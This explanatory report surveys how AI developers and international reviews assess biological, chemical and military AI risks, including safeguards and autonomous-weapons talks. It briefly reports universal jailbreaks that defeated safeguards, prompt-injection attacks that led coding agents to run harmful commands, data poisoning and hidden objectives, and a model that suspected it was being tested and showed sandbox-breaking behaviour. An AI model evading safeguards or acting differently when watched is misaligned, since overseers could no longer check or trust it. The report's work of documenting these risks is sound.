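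Anthropic used firmer language in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes Anthropic as saying in its filing that its best models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people seeking such weapons. Companies have a legal reason to describe risks fully in these filings, because investors can sue over omitted risks. The quoted wording describes what the models can do and does not mean that anyone has made a weapon with them.

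### OpenAI's precautionary finding

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs by itself. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. Earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over it.

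Every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but none reached the median expert's 42% on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. Seven specialists who spent three to five hours with the model rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found errors that could delay a partly trained user by months.

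OpenAI then tested whether the model helped people without biology training. Contractors from other scientific fields took two one-hour quizzes about dangerous biology, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic, people with the model averaged 50.5% and people without it 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the first difference is roughly −3 to +15 percentage points.

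OpenAI designed this trial to detect only a large effect, so the results are evidence against a large benefit but do not rule out a moderate one. A one-hour quiz also does not represent a determined attacker well, who OpenAI estimates would have to keep using the model for weeks or months.

OpenAI soon gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, praised the approach in *Risky Business* as an example for the industry. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a more critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had previously called its models safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but was now calling a model safe because of its safeguards. OpenAI could therefore no longer promise that a user who got past the safeguards would find little of use for making a weapon.

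### Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had passed that threshold. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. Anthropic rated the resulting risk of catastrophe as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

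The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from an invented disease. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three teams beat all of them. If specialist knowledge no longer mattered and the teams were otherwise alike, non-specialist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's suggestion that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team used the model, so it is unknown how large that advantage would have been without it on this task.

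Other tests showed why Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached CB-2. The model rarely offered ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, Anthropic reported significant uplift for seven chemists with the model compared with three who had only the internet. This result is stronger evidence of danger than a mere failure to rule it out, but the comparison group was tiny and the plans existed only on paper.

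The finding also depended on how Anthropic had worded the threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, CB-2 previously focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording, described in Anthropic's May 2026 system card for an earlier model, requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances could arguably have crossed the old threshold. One advantage of the new wording is that testers can compare a model with a specialist more easily than they can decide how much help counts as significant.

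### Findings since September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and that it fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The CB-1 finding was more definite than Anthropic's earlier statement about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, also treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the finding no longer applies only to its most powerful models.

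Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In exercises like the one on crop disease, no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The average estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but on a different task, so these figures cannot be used to rank all three models by danger.

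Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's policy has also moved since February 2026 from strict yes-or-no thresholds towards an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

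### Safeguards and their limits

Both companies use several layers of protection. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show. Staff review suspicious accounts and can ban users or, in extreme cases, inform the police.

OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of how the layers combine. On difficult prompts from specialists, the trained model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. The first filter caught 96% of biology content, and the second caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If the layers failed independently, the share of difficult attempts that got through would be

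12.1% × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%.

The true figure could be much higher, because one attack may defeat every layer of safeguards. Attackers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. The UK's AISI found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI says it patched all of them.

Filters also block legitimate research. Anthropic sells its strongest model as Fable, which is open to the public and has strict filters, and as Mythos, which gives vetted users more freedom in biology and cybersecurity. In August 2026, it loosened Fable 5's filters so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, though they still barred dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with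 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If the two cuts compound, about 9 blocks remain for every 100 at launch. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, but the counts alone don't establish this, because blocks could fall through fewer false alarms or more missed dangers.

Monitoring has led to at least one reported intervention. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This wording doesn't establish that the scientists were developing weapons, since the same research might serve a vaccine programme.

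A developer can't enforce these filters, bans or reviews on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, because the copy runs outside the developer's systems, and users can train away its refusals. The developer's remaining options are to leave dangerous material out of the training data or not to publish the model. Someone who stole a closed model could similarly run it without these safeguards. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards.

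### Conventional weapons and military targeting

Neither company's framework has a threshold for selecting military targets. OpenAI's covers biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic's mentions "weapons development" only as one example of a field where AI might automate the work of large research teams. So when Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in the Vals tests, this did not count towards any threshold.

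One reason for the omission is that the frameworks focus on new abilities that AI would give dangerous people, whereas armies already have bombs and may lawfully use them. But AI used in targeting could lead to many deaths without giving an army any new weapon. A threshold for that danger would have to measure something else, such as how often a model marks protected buildings as targets under realistic conditions.

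Usage policies, the rules that customers accept, address some of these risks. OpenAI forbids using its services to develop, acquire or use weapons, including conventional ones, although in January 2024 it dropped a broader ban on "military and warfare" uses. Anthropic also prohibits designing and producing weapons, but it can agree on exceptions with governments. A government contract can therefore replace the public rules, which is why the terms of Anthropic's contract mattered so much in its dispute with the Pentagon. The companies also enforce these rules less strictly than their rules on biology, as the unblocked requests in the Vals tests showed.

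### Who checks the developers

A developer that finds its own model too dangerous may have to delay a product, so it has a reason to understate the risk. It may also gain from exaggerating the risk, because a frightening model sounds powerful to customers and investors. The direction of any bias is therefore hard to predict.

Self-reporting has nevertheless exposed serious failures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an Anthropic report disclosing that the company left these filters off for 11 months in contractors' exchanges with its models. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The disclosure is evidence of the company's candour, but it also shows that an earlier official assessment was too favourable.

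Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed, as AISI did with its seven jailbreaks, but their work is often narrow, and the developer sets the terms. METR (2026) tested how far Opus 5.5 might accelerate AI research, but did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Developers can reasonably withhold some results from the public to avoid helping weapon-makers, but that danger is a poor reason to withhold them from government specialists. OpenAI gave AISI internal policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring models, which helped AISI find weaknesses.

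Better access would not solve every problem. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers point to Anthropic's dependence on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests usually have few participants, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than any earlier recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

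### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Developers' findings describe what a model can do, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would try to cause one and whether anyone would stop them. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident.

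The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year as a baseline, and at 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and about 14% at the higher one.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% in a scenario where companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and where AI developers kept capable models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. The scenario combines several measures, so it is little help in estimating what developers' filters could achieve alone. It also assumes there are no capable open-weight models, although some already exist.

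Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute's follow-up work found that OpenAI's o3 had probably done so by April 2025. This does not mean the annual risk is now 1.5%, because the virology test was only one of the conditions. Some experts may also have assumed that a model with such a score would greatly help in the laboratory, which the 2025 laboratory trial gave reason to doubt. Parry and colleagues report that, in a later study, respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had not seen each other's answers.

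Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The exception was natural diseases, where the median was 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for specialists. Specialists know more about how an attack might work, but people who fear such attacks may be more likely to enter the field.

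The closest comparable forecast for war covers nuclear conflict from any cause, so it does not show how much of the risk comes from AI. In a 2024 study by the same institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The experts' figure equals about 0.25% a year, which is close to the baseline other experts gave for epidemics, but for an event at least 100 times as deadly.

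It will take a long time to tell from events whether 0.3% or 1.5% is the better estimate of annual epidemic risk. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without such an epidemic. A single epidemic in one year would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but it could still happen by chance if the lower figure were right.

Forecasters can reply that researchers can test their accuracy on related questions that are resolved sooner. The results so far are a reason for caution. Models matched virologists on a written test sooner than experts predicted, but experts then overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. The first error would make a risk estimate too low and the second would make it too high, so these results do not show whether to raise or lower the 1.5% estimate.

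## What the international scientific assessments say

Most governments have too few specialists to judge developers' findings and experts' forecasts for themselves, and two international reviews of the science are meant to help them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. A United Nations panel that he co-chairs released its preliminary report in July. Both reviews discuss AI in medicine and how private groups might misuse AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but neither has a chapter on how armed forces use AI.

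### Authors and mandates

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with guidance from over 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries and three international bodies that nominated advisers. The countries include China, Israel and Ukraine but not the United States or Russia. The British government's AI Security Institute helped run the project, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the text. The writers kept full control of the content.

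The UN panel includes scientists from all the main military powers. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. No nationality may have more than two seats. Two members are from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia and Iran, but all members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings.

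The panel worked much faster than Bengio's team. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, whereas planning for the February report began a year before its release. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, so the July text is a first survey of the field. The panel's members broadly agree with the text, but none has to endorse every point.

Agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share people and sources. Besides Bengio, the scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the United Nations panel and were senior advisers to the February report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly, so it may have adopted any mistakes Bengio's team made.

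### A narrower second edition

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 report to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. They argue that a rigorous review is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, can assess the broader effects.

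This division of labour makes sense for bias or privacy, which the panel discusses, but it doesn't work for war, because the panel is not allowed to study military AI. Bengio and colleagues don't mention military use among their examples of subjects they dropped, so the narrower scope may not explain why their contents list has no chapter on it.

The restriction to general-purpose AI explains part of the omission. It would rule out a program that can only recognise tanks, but not a language model that helps choose targets, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran war. Bengio and colleagues also apply the term broadly in biology, where they include software that predicts the structure of many kinds of molecule because scientists can adapt it to many tasks.

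Some of what the assessments cover is still relevant to armed forces. They discuss automation bias and warn that AI agents can do more harm than chatbots because people have fewer chances to step in before an agent acts. But the evidence comes mostly from civilian uses, so a military planner would have to work out how these findings apply to targeting.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Bengio and colleagues find that general-purpose AI matches or beats experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that it can give some of the practical advice that people usually learn only in a laboratory. They are much less sure how far this raises the risk of an attack. Some of the experts they cite think AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Others think most novices would still be unable to obtain the equipment and materials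 and carry out the complex procedures.

The evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues includes precautions taken by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all released models with extra safeguards in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google DeepMind's first model to trigger the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

The international scientific assessments conclude that AI can probably help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. The main evidence for a substantial effect is a trial that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4, so on this point the independent assessments rely largely on a developer's test of its own product.

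The February report by Bengio and colleagues considered only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the largest practical test of whether AI helps beginners, the laboratory trial in Massachusetts whose results came out in February 2026. In that trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks about as often as those without it.

Bengio and colleagues explain why the evidence is thin. Researchers who study weapons work directly could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, and publishing their results could help an attacker. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. Most tests examine one AI tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several, so it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the danger. Data on how states use AI in this field is often classified.

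The UN panel says far less about biology, and it lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It reports that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

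The panel's claim about expertise is stronger than the evidence supports, and the panel cites no study for it in that passage. AI has greatly improved novices' scores on written tests, but the Massachusetts results show no clear drop in the skill needed for laboratory work. Those results had been public for almost five months when the panel published. The claim is easier to defend if "expertise" means knowledge alone.

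The panel also reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, which matters for misuse of any kind. A developer that tests its filters mainly in English may therefore overestimate how well they work in other languages.

Neither the panel nor Bengio and colleagues' section on biology gives a probability of an attack. When the panel's report came out, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. This statement, like a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a risk, is compatible with a high risk or a very low one.

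### Medicine and attacks on health systems

The assessment by Bengio and colleagues has no chapter on health. They mention medicine mainly in a list of harms from unreliable AI, which includes misdiagnosis and wrongful denial of care. They report that many kinds of error, such as invented facts, have generally become less common, but that no combination of methods yet makes AI reliable enough for critical fields.

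The international scientific assessments describe data poisoning and prompt injection as dangers to all kinds of AI systems. Some researchers believe ordinary security measures will be enough to protect models against tampering, while others expect hidden objectives to become harder to detect as models improve. A hospital would depend heavily on its supplier's security, which it usually cannot inspect.

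The UN panel says more about health because its mandate includes AI's benefits. It favours tools built for one medical task, since these fit existing rules for medical products and are easier to test. It considers general-purpose AI better suited to paperwork and says guardrails are needed to prevent people from inadvertently using it for clinical decisions. That comes close to a policy recommendation, although the panel's role is to inform policy without prescribing it.

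One of the panel's examples shows how much local adaptation can matter. An AI assistant in a national health app was right in 93% of first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, so it made fewer than half as many errors. At that rate, it would still make 70,000 errors in a million assessments, and the panel does not report how many errors were dangerous.

The most serious health harms in the panel's report concern mental health. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Families have alleged in court that chatbots contributed to suicides. If proved, most of these cases would count as malfunction or reckless design. They involve separate deaths over a long period, unlike a single attack on a health system.

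The panel discusses cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in general rather than on hospitals. It reports that attackers who planted instructions in documentation or code could get popular AI programming agents to carry out harmful commands up to 84% of the time. The same method produced unsafe advice in simulated medical consultations, and the 84% figure likewise applies only if the attacker already has a way in.

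### The evidence dilemma

Both reviews describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can measure its effects, so governments have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues stress that acting early is also risky, because it may lock in a measure that does not work or does harm. The panel's summary puts more weight on the danger of delay.

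An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a kind of AI tool is dangerous. Restricting the tool would cost $1 billion a year in lost research. If the tool is dangerous and remains unrestricted, the expected harm is $20 billion a year. A one-year study would settle whether the tool is dangerous.

If the restriction works perfectly, it prevents 10% × $20 billion = $2 billion of expected harm during the study, twice its cost, so the government should act at once. If it stops only 40% of the harm, it prevents $0.8 billion, and waiting is cheaper.

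The right decision therefore depends on both how dangerous the tool is and how well the restriction works. The evidence on how well restrictions work is especially weak. The panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and finds that they rarely measure their real-world effects.

Two considerations can help settle whether to act now or wait. First, it may be impossible to act on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Second, some measures are worthwhile whatever the study finds. Bengio and colleagues mention better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and medicines that work against many viruses, all of which would also help in a natural epidemic.

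### The military exclusion

The UN panel does not address autonomous weapons or any other military application of AI because of its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), whose preamble limits the panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The same limit applies to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum where governments discuss the panel's findings.

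The clause does not name chemical or biological weapons, but the panel interprets it as also excluding their malicious use where the military is concerned. The exclusion therefore depends on who is acting and why. The panel could study the danger of a private group using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, but not of a state's weapons programme using it in the same way.

It is unclear whether some cases fall within the panel's mandate. A military intelligence service that disables a hospital's computers is attacking a civilian target, and the panel does not explain whether it could examine such an attack. Surveillance by civilian authorities is clearly within its mandate. The panel warns that AI lets governments monitor whole populations, which is an early step a government could take toward drawing up a list of people to kill.

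The table shows how fully each review covers the five routes to mass deaths. "Excluded" means the review's mandate rules the subject out, and "no chapter" means its contents list includes no chapter on the subject.

| Route | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Covered, though data on states is often classified | Partly covered: non-state misuse is listed as an evidence gap, and military use is excluded |
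| War that escalates too fast | No chapter | Excluded |
| Mass target lists and autonomous weapons | No chapter, but general evidence on automation bias | Excluded for armed forces; partly covered for surveillance by civilian authorities |
| Disabled hospitals or medical supply | Partly covered, in a chapter on cyberattacks | Partly covered, as attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Tampering with a shared clinical system | Partly covered, as attacks on AI systems in general | Partly covered, as attacks on AI systems in general |

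The panel first met three days after missiles hit the school in Minab, when the war had just begun. Its report describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The panel could not examine how US forces used Claude, another Anthropic model, in the war.

One of the panel's findings is still relevant to targeting. The panel observes that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggests that people should concentrate on decisions that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement. Approving a strike involves all of these, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can give them little thought. However, the panel cannot observe how often such reviews fail in command posts.

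### Why states drew the line there

The public record does not give the states' reasons. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that diplomats negotiated in New York for several months before the vote. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes two speeches about the panel. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, emphasised fair access to AI and help with building expertise, while Denmark, for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence. The summary does not mention the military limit or any objection to it, although states may have raised objections during the negotiations.

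A likely explanation is that the General Assembly already dealt with military AI separately. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it first took up military AI in 2024. It adopted its first resolution on military AI that December, on the recommendation of its disarmament committee, eight months before it set up the panel. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), had 22 sponsors, including the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia.

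States also have obvious reasons to keep outside scientists away from their weapons. A panel with a military mandate might not have won consensus, and without consensus it could have lost members from the countries whose AI matters most. This is an inference from the states' interests, and none of them gave this reason in the recorded speeches.

### Research outside the two reviews

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) is a summary of views submitted by governments, not a scientific assessment. Under the 2024 resolution, the Secretary-General was to ask for these views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to list existing and proposed norms. The summary shows which opportunities and dangers governments acknowledge, but it cannot show whether a targeting system works as its owner claims.

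Research institutes fill part of the gap. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced the studies of nuclear escalation and of targeting software discussed earlier. Its study by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink is especially relevant because it examines how civilian AI can endanger international peace, a subject the UN splits by treating civilian and military AI separately.

SIPRI notes that governments long discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, and have paid more attention to its other uses only since 2023. This may be one reason so little public research measures the effects of decision-support systems, even though armies already use them to find targets.

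The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross contributes legal expertise, including an online casebook for teaching lawyers. In that casebook, Duranleau-Hendrickx's *Artificial Intelligence use for Military Purposes* weighs the claim that AI makes operations more efficient against concerns about international humanitarian law. Legal analysis can establish what an attacker must check before a strike, but not how often a particular system mistakes civilians for fighters.

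None of these bodies is set up like the UN panel on civilian AI, whose members are appointed by the General Assembly, include scientists from rival powers and must report every year. A similar panel for military AI could agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as an AI-assisted strike, so that figures from different wars can be compared. It could also propose standard tests for targeting software.

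The main objection is that such a panel would have no access to secret data. Governments would fight over its membership, and a finding of "no evidence of harm" might reassure the public when the evidence was only classified. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem with biological weapons, but can still draw on published results and harmless substitute tasks. Scientists could similarly study targeting with simulated battlefields and public casualty records. They would learn how general-purpose models and human reviewers tend to fail, but little about the accuracy of the classified systems that armies use.

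## Arms talks, treaty bodies and health agencies

The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI, but governments discuss it in several other forums. Nearly all the agreements they have reached there are voluntary. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons are binding on their members and apply regardless of the tools used to design a weapon. The European Union's AI law is also binding, but it exempts military use.

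| Subject | Forum or instrument | What it has produced on AI | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Agreed elements of a possible instrument; two more years of talks | No |
| Other military AI | UN General Assembly; summits on responsible military AI | Exchanges of views and voluntary principles | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Statements by governments | Pledges that humans will control their use | No |
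| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | No rules specific to AI | The general ban binds members |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectorate | Research projects and expert advice | The general ban binds members; the advice does not |
| Health | World Health Organization; national and EU device laws | Guidance on large AI models; safety rules for medical software | The guidance is voluntary; device laws bind manufacturers |
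| AI in the EU | AI Act | Duties for developers and users | Yes, except for military use |

### Autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 members can add protocols on new kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The talks began in 2014, and a group of government experts has led them since 2017.

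From 2024 to 2026 the group had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing down what an agreement could contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty or a voluntary code. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for rules in two tiers. The first would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and the second would restrict the rest. States still disagreed about which weapons belonged in each tier.

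#### Defining the weapon

The definition would determine which weapons any later rules cover. In December 2025 the group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three abilities in the definition, partly to keep guided missiles out of it. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom argued that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude some weapons. For example, the maker of a weapon that homes in on any radar signal could claim that it detects a signal without identifying anything.

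China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to drop it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and the word might exclude systems that injure people or destroy property.

The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained the final definition shortly before the group adopted it. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A missile battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even if its crew normally fires it by hand. He also said that the definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets chosen by personnel, such as a particular military formation. It would thus exclude a drone in Ukraine that can only follow the vehicle its pilot has marked, but cover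 one sent to find and attack any tank in an area. States may still contest these explanations because the chair gave them orally.

#### The report of September 2026

The group finished after midnight on the last day of its mandate. In den Bosch had proposed that it "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a deadline as met after it has passed. This probably explains why he dates the report to 4 September and others date it to 5 September. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding but says it could lead to treaty negotiations.

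In den Bosch summarised the report a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to that summary, the report affirms that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. States should be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances, and should take steps to reduce the risks throughout the weapon's life.

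IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They reportedly removed requirements from earlier drafts that weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethics into account, and that a human review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The reported cuts also included references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out how a system chose a target and who was responsible for the choice.

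The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, and neither government answered its questions. But Austria complained openly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, though it did not name them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also calls the final report "significantly watered down". The claim that the text became weaker at the end is well supported, but the claim about who removed the clause on human review depends mainly on the Post's sources.

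#### Human review of targets chosen by AI

A person who looks at each target before an attack may notice that a supposed barracks has a playground. The review also lets investigators identify the person who approved the strike. These are strong reasons for the clause, especially where there is time to check.

However, the clause would have banned most autonomous weapons if applied to every target, because these weapons select their targets after a person activates them. Ships use automatic guns against missiles that arrive within seconds, too fast for a crew to review each one. A narrower rule could exempt these defences and require review before attacks on people or buildings.

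Even a narrow rule would need to define a review. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a file has formally reviewed it. To change practice in command posts, the clause would have had to specify what information the reviewer must see, and perhaps how many cases one person may handle in an hour. The reported clause seems to have been a minimum safeguard without that detail.

The remaining wording is even more open to interpretation. Russia holds that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that the terms control and human judgement do not mean constant direct control and create no new legal standard. States have therefore agreed on a phrase without settling what it requires of an officer.

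#### Existing law or a new treaty

Russia, the United States, Türkiye and the states that want a treaty all agree that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether the law's general duties are enough to govern a machine that selects targets.

The best argument for relying on existing law is that its duties already apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. In talks reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that "human judgment and control" is a new term that states interpret differently, and that making it a legal standard could create loopholes and disputes where the present rules are clear. It preferred to spell out what existing law requires and which practical measures help armies comply. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm from attacks, so restrictions might lead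 to more deaths. A treaty that the leading military powers refuse to join would also fail to restrain their weapons.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law sets out what an attacker must achieve but not how much control over a machine this requires. Before an attack, a commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and he cannot do this honestly if he cannot foresee what a weapon will strike. Austria warns that without common rules, each country will set its own standard. A treaty could set limits in advance on where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. States have acted early before. In 1995 they added a protocol to the same convention banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which armies had not yet put into wide use.

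The September deletions weaken the case that existing law is enough. If that law already rules out unreliable and unpredictable weapons, restating the point in a non-binding text should have been easy to accept. The United States could answer that neither word has a settled legal meaning, and that a court or a rival might later read more into them. But it would then be conceding that states do not agree on what the law requires of these weapons, and a treaty would be meant to reduce that uncertainty.

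#### The Review Conference

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations.

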